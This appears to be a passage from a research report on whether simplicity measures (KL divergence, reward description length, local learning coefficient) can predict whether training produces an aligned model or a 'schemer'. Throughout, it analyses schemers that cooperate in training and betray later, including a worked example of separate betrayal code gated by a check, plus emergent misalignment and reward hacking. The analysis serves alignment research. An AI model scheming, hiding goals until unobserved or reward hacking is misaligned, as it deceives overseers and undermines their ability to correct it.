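KL divergence from the starting model compares the two models' outputs and ignores their weights. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that reinforcement learning tends to find the high-reward solutions that are closest to the starting model by this measure, even without a penalty for moving away. This happens because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, so it mostly changes how often the model gives answers it already sometimes gives.

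Suppose the reward is for naming any even digit, and the model says "4" with probability 0.3, "2" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit otherwise. If it drops the odd digits and keeps the 3-to-1 ratio, its divergence from the original is log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 1.3 bits. If it always says "2," the divergence is log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all say "2" would lead to the more distant solution. (KL divergence isn't symmetric. In the other direction both values are infinite, because neither new model ever says an odd digit.)

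Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its older abilities a model forgot, with an R² of 0.96 in a small network and 0.71 in language models. The size, sparsity and rank of the weight changes were less reliable predictors. These results concern forgetting rather than motivation. A simplicity measure is grounded only if training is biased towards low scores on it.

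| Measure | Invariance | Additivity | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | no, depends on the random map | no known rule | indirect: lower values go with better accuracy |
| Smallest sufficient adapter rank | unaffected by rescaling or rotation, but not by every change of coordinates | the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks | untested for goals |
| Smallest compressed adapter | no, depends on the compression method | no known rule | untested for goals |
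| KL divergence from the start | yes, once the direction is fixed | adds over successive outputs, but not over parts of a network | reinforcement learning tends towards low values |

None of these measures helps the simplicity argument when two motivations produce the same behavior in training. If a saint and a schemer give the same outputs on the training inputs, they have the same KL divergence on those inputs. The smallest update that produces those outputs is also a single update, whichever motivation it installs. Scoring the two separately would require specifying how they differ on other inputs.

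### What narrow fine-tuning shows

Emergent misalignment offers a test with real models. A model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, may start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The financial examples fit both "give risky financial advice" and "be harmful," so something other than the examples must determine which one the model learns.

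In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to change the result by varying the course of training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, with learning rates that fell smoothly in some runs and rose and fell in cycles in others. They looked for a run that fitted the advice better than another run but did less damage elsewhere. The largest such advantage was about 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only 1.5 to 4 points on the largest question sets. The search covered one model and one dataset, so it doesn't rule out that other changes to training might find a better-behaved solution.

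The starting model was more informative. Zhang and colleagues used only its internal signals on each question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how harmful the later answers would be, with an R² of 0.2 to 0.5. The harmfulness of the pretrained model's own answers was less predictive, with an average correlation of about 0.3. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to questions that the starting model represented as closer to the training examples. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, though averaging the questions in small groups and choosing the best layer probably made it look stronger.

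These results favor measuring from the pretrained model, since random weights contain no information about which questions resemble financial advice. But they don't show that the models learned a single simple goal of being harmful. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half. The internal direction associated with misalignment also differed between models. In one comparison, the directions from training on bad medical advice and on insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, where 1 means identical. If "be harmful" is something different in each model, it has no single complexity score.

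Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated between examples of bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model, and another round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. Anyone who had attributed the cure to good behavior being simpler would have been explaining an effect of answer length.

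### When the path decides

If each extra bit halved a network's probability, a schemer's network that was 5 bits simpler than a saint's would be 32 times as likely. Early in training, however, the model doesn't understand its situation well enough to scheme, so in every run it first acquires some other goal. If it later switches to scheming in one run out of 1,000, 0.1% of the trained models will be schemers. A 50-bit gap would give the same 0.1%, unless it also made the switch more likely.

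In general,

P(end) = Σ P(middle) × P(end | middle),

where the sum runs over the states the model could be in partway through. A score of the end state is enough only if it predicts the whole sum. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that gets caught and penalized for a reward hack a few times early on, and so never tries a subtler version that would pay. They consider this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible and say that it would make their own model unhelpful.

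Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, demonstrated path dependence experimentally. They gave copies of a partly pretrained model different text for the last 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of pretraining, then fine-tuned all the copies identically. After supervised fine-tuning, a copy that ended pretraining on web text and one that ended on safety text refused harmful requests about equally often. The same preference training then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. The safety text had this effect only when it came last, and the effect nearly vanished when the 500 million tokens were a tiny share of pretraining.

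Pretraining doesn't always have such a lasting influence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that in some families of models, the pretrained model's pattern of sycophancy across test items predicts little of the final pattern, because post-training reorders the items. The order of the later stages matters too. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that two models with the same accuracy can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning, depending on their earlier training. Scores measured separately for each stage therefore can't simply be added.

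Earlier training affects later training only through the current weights, the optimizer's running records and the place in the schedule. So a measure could in principle account for the path training takes by starting again from the current state at every stage. It would then have to give the chance of moving from each state to the next, which a single ranking of goals by simplicity can't do.

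## Must two descriptions of the same motivation get the same score?

A ranking of goals by simplicity also needs a single score for each goal. But there are endlessly many ways to write down one goal, some of them far longer than others, even though an agent that planned perfectly would make the same choices under all of them. (Goals that agree only on the training inputs are a separate problem.)

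### Rewriting a goal without changing it

A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and an agent with that utility function chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose we replace u with

u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive.

The expected value of u′ is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that no other change to u preserves all preferences between gambles. But if a and b each have a million random digits, u′ takes millions of bits to write down, even if u is just the number of gold coins.

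Rewards allow even more freedom. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for an action a that leads from state s to state s′. Here it describes what the agent itself pursues, which may differ from what training rewards. The agent maximizes its return, the sum of its rewards after multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. Now choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and let

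R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

What the agent gains from the potential on entering a state cancels what it loses on leaving, so

return under R′ = return under R − Φ(starting state).

The agent can't affect where it starts, so its optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions) stays the same. This rewriting is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse, that no other change to the reward is certain to preserve them, apart from rescaling and adding a constant.

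Take a grid of nine squares, numbered in rows from the top left, with an agent on square 1 and gold on square 9. At each step the agent can stay or move to a neighboring square. It gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends on square 9 and 0 for any other, and γ is 0.9. The potential is arbitrary:

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

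If the agent goes through squares 2, 3 and 6 to square 9 and stays there, its original return is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. A route with two extra moves gives 5.90. Under the shaped reward, the first four steps of the short route earn −5.2, 2.5, −2.3 and −2, so the agent seems to be penalized for reaching the gold. But both returns fall by 7, the potential of square 1, to 0.29 and −1.10, so the short route is still better by the same amount.

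Now suppose the eight nonzero potentials are random numbers of 1,000 bits each. The shaped reward will almost certainly take about 8,000 bits more to write than the original. No program can avoid this, because the reward for staying on any of those eight squares is −0.1Φ, so anyone who has the shaped reward can work out the potentials. The score for wanting gold rises from perhaps 100 bits to 8,100, although the agent wants exactly what it wanted before. Raw code length therefore measures the description rather than the motivation, and the distortion can be far larger than the 50 bits that Carlsmith thinks a schemer's goal might save.

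### Which rewards count as the same goal?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of behavior unchanged. Some of these changes preserve behavior only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a box is equally likely to contain gold or silver. One agent values gold at 1 and silver at 0, and another does the reverse. Opening a box is worth ½ to both, so they behave alike. But if every box is filled with gold, opening one is worth 1 to the first agent and 0 to the second. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same.

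| What has to stay the same | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies in every environment | shaping, positive scaling |
| Ranking of all policies in one environment | shaping, positive scaling, redistribution |
| Choices of a noisily rational agent in one environment | shaping, redistribution |
| Optimal policies in one environment | all of these, and anything else that keeps the best actions best |

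(A noisily rational agent takes better actions more often but not always. Doubling its rewards would make it more reliable, which is why scaling is missing from that row.)

The first row seems right for comparing motivations, since a goal should determine what an agent would do if its surroundings changed. The later rows can group together goals that would lead to different behavior once the odds in the boxes differ.

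All four rows assume we know how the agent plans. Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead and is on square 8, right beside the gold. Under the original reward, it steps onto the gold. Under the shaped reward, that step earns −3 and stepping back to square 5 earns 3.2, so it moves away from the gold. Two rewards that describe the same goal for a perfect planner therefore describe different goals for this agent. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) notes that shaping can also make the best policy easier or harder to learn, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

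### Taking the shortest description

One repair is to give a goal the length of the shortest description in its class:

C(goal) = min { K(R′) : R′ is equivalent to R }.

In the grid, every shaped version now gets the same score as the one-line rule. The score still depends on the programming language, but no longer on which equivalent reward someone wrote down.

The chain rule for program length also survives. If W is the world model, then

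min K(W, R′) = K(W) + min K(R′ | W*) + O(1),

because K(W) is the same whichever R′ we pick. Combining two goals is harder. Rescaling a desire for gold doesn't change it, and neither does rescaling a desire for safety, but an agent with both desires needs an exchange rate between them. Neither class contains that number, so the combined goal may need more bits than the two goals do separately.

Nobody can search through all programs, but Jenner and Gleave tried a practical alternative, using gradient descent to look for the potential that made a reward as sparse, or as smooth over time, as possible. In a 10-by-10 grid with one rewarding square, they hid the goal by shaping the reward with the distance to that square or with random numbers, and the method recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on rewards that learning algorithms had inferred from simulated preferences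 or demonstrations. These stayed noisy, which suggests that they weren't just shaped versions of the intended reward. Jenner and Gleave wanted rewards that people could read, and they recommend trying several cost functions because a reward can be easy to understand for different reasons. For ranking goals, that variety is a drawback, since which goal counts as simpler might depend on the cost function.

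### Adding up the descriptions

A second repair adds the prior probabilities of all the equivalent descriptions and takes the negative logarithm of the total. If a goal has one description of 20 bits and 3,072 of 30 bits, and each extra bit halves the probability, the total is 2^−18 and the goal scores 18 bits. Zhang and colleagues similarly added up the starting probabilities of all the weight settings that compute a given function.

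This repair makes the score independent of the description and gives an exact form of additivity, with no error term:

−log P(W, goal) = −log P(W) − log P(goal | W).

The prior is the weak point, because having many equivalent descriptions makes a goal more likely only if training selects descriptions with the probabilities the prior assigns them, and nobody has shown that networks acquire goals this way.

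### Converting rewards to a standard form

The third repair converts each reward to a standard form before scoring it. The best-known method comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, who wanted to compare rewards without training an agent on each. Their standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

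where E is an average over a random action A and two independent random states, S and S′. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term falls, but the average of −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount. Changes to the potential of s′ cancel in a similar way.

In the grid, with all nine squares equally likely, the standard form of the original reward is 8/9 for a step that ends on square 9 and −1/9 for any other step. The shaped reward has the same standard form. For example, the four terms for the step from square 1 to square 2 add up to −5.2 + 1.54 + 3.29 + 0.26 = −0.11, or about −1/9.

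The EPIC distance between two rewards is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their standard forms. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and opposite ones have a distance of 1. In one of the paper's examples, two rewards lead to the same best route through a grid as long as every move succeeds. Their distance is still 0.27, because the best routes differ if the agent sometimes slips.

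EPIC doesn't correct for redistribution. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) does, and then divides each reward by its size. The resulting distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in a given environment the same way. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and measured how much an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward in a pair. This loss had a correlation of 0.86 with a STARC distance and 0.78 with EPIC. The distance is difficult to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated task with continuous movement, the estimate was about 0.9 for a reward and its shaped version, though the true distance is 0, and 1.7 for the reward and its opposite.

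These distances can tell us whether two rewards express the same goal, but not which of two goals is simpler. The size of the standardized reward can't serve as a score, since dividing by size makes every goal equally large. Its code length can. Suppose rewards are tables of fractions, scaled so that the largest entry is 1 or −1, and a program c computes the standard form from any member of a class. The standard form belongs to the class too, so

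shortest description ≤ K(standard form) ≤ shortest description + length of c + O(1).

Levin's coding theorem gives a similar bound for the summed prior if each description has probability 2^−K, so all three repairs agree up to a constant. But that constant includes c, which might easily take a few hundred bits, so the repairs can still disagree about a 50-bit gap. The constant also includes the random states in the formula. If square 9 had probability p instead of 1/9, the unscaled standard form would be 1 − p and −p, and a p with a million random digits would add those digits to the score.

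STARC requires the step that removes shaping and redistribution to be linear, so the standard form of a sum of two rewards is the sum of their standard forms. Dividing each standard form by its size then breaks this additivity, because it discards the relative scale of the two rewards.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a goal

A larger problem appears when we don't know how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who wants to work out a person's preferences but knows only the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. They model the person as a reward R and a planner p that turns any reward into a policy, so π = p(R). Every reward fits the observed policy, because some planner turns that reward into π.

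One might hope that the simplest split would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd splits are among the simplest:

- The planner follows π whatever the reward is, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

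The proof is short. In every split, running the planner on the reward produces π, so no split can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Given π, a few lines of code can build any of the three splits, so none of them is much longer than that program. "A few lines" assumes a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a rigged one could make their result false.

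The same method reverses any goal. If a planner p pursues R, then a planner that does the opposite of what its reward favors will produce the same behavior when given −R. The two descriptions differ in complexity by only a few bits, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a system that competently helps humanity from one that wants to harm humanity but always does the opposite of what it wants.

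The paper also conjectures that the split people would consider reasonable is probably much more complex than the absurd ones, though its arguments for this are weaker than its proof. A reasonable split would have to include the exact strength of every human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to extract preferences from behavior. These arguments show that a reasonable split takes many bits, but they don't show that it takes more than π does. The shortest program for π might work by running a planner on a goal. In that case the reasonable split would be about as short as any, and the absurd ones would be only a few bits longer because they add a wrapper around it. The reversed goal would still be nearly as simple as the real one.

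For arguments about schemers, the worst consequence is for additivity. Suppose a model's policy takes 1,000,000 bits. Ignoring a few bits here and there, its complexity could be divided in any of these ways:

| Split of the same policy | Planner | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed behavior and no goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Greedy planner, rewarded for following the policy | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Capable planner that wants gold | 999,900 | 100 |

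The total is stable, but the goal's share can range from none of it to all of it. Taking the shortest split, or adding up the probabilities of all the splits, would give the policy a single score but leave no separate score for the goal. A standard form avoids this only by fixing the planner in advance, as EPIC and STARC do when they assume an agent that ranks policies by expected return. Hubinger's sum similarly assumes that the saint and the schemer have the same optimization procedure.

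### What could pick out the right split

Changing the simplicity measure doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the first absurd split remains among the simplest when the measure also counts running time, and so do the other two if the planner can read the reward's source code. Limiting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy planner, and limiting only the reward's complexity favors the empty reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex rules out all three splits, but it allows equally arbitrary ones that follow one absurd recipe in some situations and another in the rest.

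They propose adding "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which no observation of behavior could establish. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. One common assumption is that people are noisily rational. If the amount of noise is known, the policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, and the standard forms work again. But if the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of human behavior will be completely accurate, and they cite experiments in which inaccurate models led to large errors in the inferred reward.

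The agent's internal structure is the other source of help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet, perhaps because she wants his money, or perhaps because she wants to flatter him by losing. One algorithm might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. Another might estimate it from Bob's confident manner and call if it is below one half. Both algorithms call in this hand, but reading the code shows what Alice wants, provided that the variable labeled as her chance of winning represents that. This is harder to check in a brain or a neural network, where the variables have no labels.

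Researchers can experiment on a network in ways they can't on Alice. If they found a component that seemed to hold the network's goal, they could replace "gold" with "silver" and see whether the network competently pursued silver. A planner that follows π regardless of the reward would behave as before. The result would be evidence for one split over another, but the researchers would still have to decide which component to edit and what counts as competent pursuit.

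Whether that evidence matters depends on what a motivation is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats motivations as a way of modeling an AI's inputs and outputs, and does not claim that the AI contains a mechanism for each one. On that view, two splits of the same policy describe the same motivation and should get the same score. If a motivation is instead whatever in the network explains its choices, the splits imply different things about the network, and a measure may score them differently even though the policy behaves identically on every input.

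## Can a measure separate motivations that behave alike during training?

A program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop, or it can multiply n by n + 1 and halve the result. These are different algorithms with the same output for every n. A saint and a schemer, by contrast, give the same outputs on the training inputs but not on some later ones. Some measures distinguish the two adding programs but not the saint and the schemer, and others do the reverse.

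### Scoring functions and scoring algorithms

A function-level measure scores the table of inputs and outputs, not how a network computes it. Examples are the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the table and the total probability at initialization of the weight settings that produce it. The two adding programs have the same table, so a function-level measure must score them the same. An algorithm-level measure scores the computation itself, so it can give them different scores.

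If the table covers all inputs, a function-level measure can separate a saint from a schemer, since their outputs eventually differ. Belrose and Pope use a measure of this kind in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, arguing that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior drastically in response to subtle cues that it could get away with scheming. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because honest models also have to react strongly to small changes in a text, such as the addition of the word "not." If the table covers only the training inputs, the saint and the schemer have the same table, so no function-level measure can separate them.

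The essay's main argument also depends on whether one counts functions or algorithms. Belrose and Pope describe a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost none of the functions that fit the training examples add other pairs of numbers correctly. Someone who considered all these functions equally likely would expect the network to fail on new problems, but networks trained to add do generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that the large number of goals that would produce a schemer is likewise no reason to expect one.

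Several critics replied that we should count programs or settings of the weights, because a simple function has far more of them than a complicated one. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* explains why with dead code (code that never runs). Padding a 1,000-bit program with dead code can make nearly 2^1000 different 2,000-bit programs, all with the same output. A function that needs all 2,000 bits has no room for padding. A random 2,000-bit program is therefore vastly more likely to compute the simple function, so counting programs correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

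Belrose and Pope give a similar parody of the simplicity argument, in which a network that memorizes its training data should be simpler than one that generalizes, because it can do something trivial on all other inputs, such as always answering zero. The parody leaves out the space needed to store the memorized answers. Each sum takes about 14.3 bits, so 992 of them take about 14,000 bits, and a program that adds doesn't need to store any of them. A schemer doesn't need such a list either, because it works out how to behave in training using the same general abilities that a saint has. The parody therefore doesn't refute the simplicity argument for schemers, although that argument still needs a measure of simplicity.

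### Programs as points in a continuous space

Murfet and Troiani developed an algorithm-level measure for ordinary programs. They work with Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The machine follows a table of rules. For each combination of current state and symbol being read, a rule specifies the symbol to write, the state to enter and the direction to move. A universal machine can run any such table by looking up the rules one at a time.

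An ordinary program is a table of fixed entries, with nothing between one table and the next. Murfet and Troiani fill these gaps with what they call noisy codes, in which each entry is a probability distribution over possible values. Whenever the universal machine needs an entry, it draws a fresh value from that entry's distribution, so it sometimes misreads the program. An ordinary program is a noisy code with no chance of error, and the loss at nearby noisy codes depends on how much misreadings worsen the program's output.

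Let q(x) be how often input x occurs. The local learning coefficient λ of a correct program is the same for the loss as for the simpler quantity

H = Σ q(x) × (probability of a wrong output on x)².

Suppose a program reads one critical entry once, and misreads it with probability w. Any misreading spoils the output, so H = w² and λ is ½. Now suppose that another program reads the same entry three times and goes with the majority. It fails only if at least two readings are wrong, which has a probability of

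3w² − 2w³.

For small w, H is then about 9w⁴, so λ is ¼. Without errors, the two programs give the same output on every input, but their λs differ.

This difference affects which program a Bayesian learner prefers. Both programs fit any data equally well, so by the free-energy formula the odds in favor of the majority vote grow like n^(¼), where n is the number of examples. At a million examples they are about 32 to 1, leaving out constant factors. Murfet and Troiani warn that the smaller terms in the formula may matter a good deal for programs, and they consider λ a starting point for the theory. They use "structural Bayesianism" to mean the view that Bayesian statistics can favor one internal structure over another even when the predictions are the same.

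Murfet and Troiani's main worked example is a machine that accepts a string of A's and B's if it contains an A. It moves right past each B, and when it reaches an A it enters the "accept" state and stays where it is. The machine has six rules, which allow 30 kinds of misreading. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters and checked the effect of a single misreading. Of the 30 kinds, 24 never changed the answer. For example, once the machine has accepted, the symbol it writes doesn't affect the answer. But misreading the rule that keeps it in "accept" can make its answer wrong on all three strings that begin with A, because the machine applies this rule in its last step.

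They also compared this machine with a second one that solves the same task but writes different symbols and moves differently. They looked at one kind of error, in which the machine fails to enter "accept" on reading an A. In both machines, a single error of this kind makes the machine answer incorrectly only on BA, where it reads the A in the last step. Both machines therefore had the same curvature of H and the same value of λ in this direction. The framework can separate programs with the same outputs, but this comparison isn't an example of that, and the paper doesn't calculate the full λ of either machine.

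### Must the favored program be the shorter one?

λ is connected to program length. An entry that a program never uses can take any value without affecting the loss, so unused entries tend to lower λ. This is the dead-code argument with volume in place of a count. In Murfet and Troiani's set-up, every table has the same number of entries, so a "shorter" program must be one that depends on fewer of them.

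Still, the majority vote has a lower λ than the single reading, even though it takes extra code. Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, had already used error correction to argue that the Bayesian preference for simplicity isn't only a preference for short descriptions. The later paper gives a general bound. Choose d kinds of misreading and rule out all others. If the program still gives the right output after any C of the allowed errors, then

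λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

The string-checking machine tolerates any single error of the 24 harmless kinds, so its λ for those errors is at most 24/4 = 6. Without error correction, the bound would be 12.

This result has two limits that matter for comparing programs. It gives only an upper bound on λ, so a program with a bound of 6 could still have a higher λ than one with a bound of 12. It also covers only errors in the chosen set. If every kind of error is possible, the machine can misread the final state it has to write, and no later step can correct the mistake.

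The extra code that does the correcting can also fail. Suppose the vote breaks if one entry of the voting code is misread, which happens with probability v. The chance of a wrong output is then about 3w² + v, and λ is ¼ + ½ = ¾. The program without a vote still has a λ of ½, so it is now favored by the same 32 to 1. Murfet and Troiani therefore say that whether error correction lowers λ depends on which errors are possible.

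Counting bits could rank two networks' motivations in the wrong order, because a goal stored in several places takes more space than a goal stored once but may better survive small changes to the weights. Nobody has established that training favors this kind of error correction. Some attention heads in transformers take over when other heads are disabled, which might be an example, but that redundancy could have other causes.

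### The choice of universal machine

The λ of a program also depends on the universal machine that runs it. Murfet and Troiani give the example of a machine that detects a certain part of a program, skips the computation and looks up the result in a built-in list. The program and its outputs are unchanged, but errors in the skipped part no longer increase the loss, so the loss no longer reflects that part's structure. Murfet and Troiani think it is "probably unreasonable" to expect one true geometry for each program.

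Program length has the same problem, but the invariance theorem limits how much it can differ between two universal machines. Murfet and Troiani know of no such theorem for the geometry of noisy codes, and they say it is unclear what one could hope to prove.

In a neural network, the weights are like the program and the architecture is like the universal machine. Each training run fixes the architecture, so the harder question is whether slightly changing a weight resembles introducing an error into the algorithm the network carries out. Murfet and Troiani built their noisy codes so that every small change corresponds to a definite pattern of misreadings. They say most other ways of making programs continuous would lack this property. They hope that the loss near a neural network's weights also reflects the network's internal structure, but present this as a hypothesis.

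### The inputs that define a neighborhood

Local volume and λ both depend on which nearby networks count as behaving well enough, and that depends on the inputs used to check their behavior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* distinguishes two kinds of neighborhood. A loss neighborhood contains nearby weights that do well on a set of questions with known answers. A KL neighborhood, the kind used in the local-volume experiments described earlier, requires inputs but no correct answers, so researchers can define one with any inputs, including situations that never came up in training.

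Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the normal one even on clean training images, where the two behaved alike. The measure can separate them with training inputs alone because it also uses the outputs of many altered copies of each network. Two networks that behave alike on every training image can still respond differently when their weights change.

Such a measure still can't detect a weight that has no effect on the chosen inputs. A schemer could have separate code for behaving well and for betrayal, with a check that decides between them, like Murfet and Troiani's programs that handle different inputs by independent routes. If λ were measured only on training inputs, the code for betrayal would add nothing to it. The check would add something, because an error in it could lead to betrayal during training. But a harmless check, such as one that decides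 which language to answer in, could add just as much.

The choice of inputs can even reverse a ranking. Suppose every entry in a noisy code has one possible misreading. An entry adds ½ to λ if its misreading can change some output by itself, and nothing if the misreading never has any effect. Probabilities of error can't be negative, so an error in one entry can't offset an error in another. Now suppose a saint and a schemer each have a goal that takes 20 entries, and the schemer has 16 more for working out that it should cooperate for now. These numbers are invented, and the code that the two models share cancels out of the comparison.

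| Contribution to λ | Saint | Schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, on training inputs | 10 | 0 |
| Extra reasoning, on training inputs | 0 | 8 |
| Total on training inputs | 10 | 8 |
| Total on training and later inputs | 10 | 18 |

Any error in the saint's goal changes its behavior in training. The schemer would cooperate equally well whether it wanted stamps or music, so the content of its goal adds nothing to its complexity on training inputs. On those inputs, the schemer is therefore simpler than the saint by 2, which at a million examples means odds of 10^12 to 1 in its favor. Once the inputs include situations where the schemer acts on its goal, the content of that goal affects its behavior, and the schemer is more complex than the saint by 8.

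This is close to a geometric version of the counting argument. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay makes the same point by comparing strings. "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness," and whatever is in memory can fill the blank. The table exaggerates the effect by treating every possible content as a working long-term goal. Some errors would produce a short-term goal or none at all, and the model would then have no reason to cooperate. The example also depends on the model having a separate place for the goal, which many researchers doubt.

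A measure meant to predict what training produces should use the training inputs, because later inputs can't influence the updates. But a λ of 8 is then the score of a family of schemers with different goals, not of any one motivation. Measuring on a wider range of inputs distinguishes these schemers, but the resulting score no longer determines how likely training is to produce them.

Rare inputs also cause a practical problem. In an earlier example, the saint and schemer differed by 10 nats on one input in 10,000. Scherlis and Belrose used 1,024 images to measure one of their networks, and a sample of that size would miss such an input about 90% of the time. If the sample contained it once, the average divergence would be 10/1,024 ≈ 0.0098 nats, still just under their usual cutoff of 0.01. λ avoids this problem in theory, because every input counts, however rare, as the tolerance shrinks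 to zero. Actual estimates use a finite tolerance, so they still have the problem.

If researchers added inputs that would make a schemer betray them, they could watch what the model does instead of using the measure. A measure would be more useful for detecting schemers if it worked without such inputs, as it did for the poisoned image classifier. Scherlis and Belrose also see a use for narrow sets of inputs, speculating that a language model's local volume on a set of math problems might indicate how hard it is "thinking" about them. A model would then have a different complexity score for each kind of task.

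### Is a goal more than a pattern of behavior?

So far this report has treated a saint and a schemer as having different motivations, but people disagree about what makes this true. Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behavior. On this view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people can summarize those habits as a goal if they find it convenient. The opposing view, which they call goal realism, holds that a system has an internal goal that precedes and explains its behavior.

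Belrose and Pope support their view with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at small black dots, which in nature are usually flies. Evolution can't have selected for wanting flies rather than wanting dots, because both lead to the same snaps. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution needed only to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that there is no precise inner goal for it to get right.

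In another example, a hospital's planning system generates many possible plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The system has an explicit inner objective. But Belrose and Pope expect that if it considered vastly more plans, it would start choosing strange ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than clever schemes to prevent lawsuits. Someone who scored the complexity of "minimize lawsuits" would therefore be scoring a poor description of the system's behavior.

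Critics replied that a reductionist can just as well reduce goals to mechanisms inside the system. One later reviewer of the essay called doing away with goals "greedy reductionism." The hospital example is consistent with the critics' reply. The classifier determines what the system pursues only in combination with the language model and the rule for choosing between plans, and all three are internal mechanisms.

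The two sides also disagree about whether trained networks have a separate place for a goal. Belrose and Pope think such a "goal slot" would be wasteful, because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep knowledge its current goal never requires. They add that networks usually do better when trained as a whole than when assembled from separate modules. Their critics point out that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, and organisms turned out very modular. Neither argument settles how large networks are organized, which has to be studied through experiments on their internals.

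Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback argument. The main claim was that one can't assume all possible outcomes are equally likely. If that is right, the counting argument fails regardless of what goals are. But a simplicity measure has to address what goals are, because that determines which things must have the same score.

### What each view requires of a measure

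In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior changes in some possible scenario, and that a difference in goals that didn't affect behavior in any scenario would have no practical consequences. If they are right, two networks with the same outputs on every input have the same goal and should get the same score. Function-level measures always give them the same score, just as a shortest description gives one score to rewards that are equivalent everywhere. The λ of a single network can differ between them, as it does between the program with a majority vote and the program without one.

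Under reductionism, a saint and a schemer are different because they behave differently in some possible scenario. But Belrose and Pope also want to reduce questions about goals to questions about behavior observable in the training data. By this narrower standard, a saint and a schemer that behave alike throughout training would have the same goal. To tell them apart, a reductionist has to consider behavior in possible scenarios outside training, so the measure has to cover inputs that nobody has tested.

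A difference between two models that doesn't show in any of their current outputs can still affect what they do later if developers keep training them. The networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the earlier example compute the same function, but the same training step changes them very differently.

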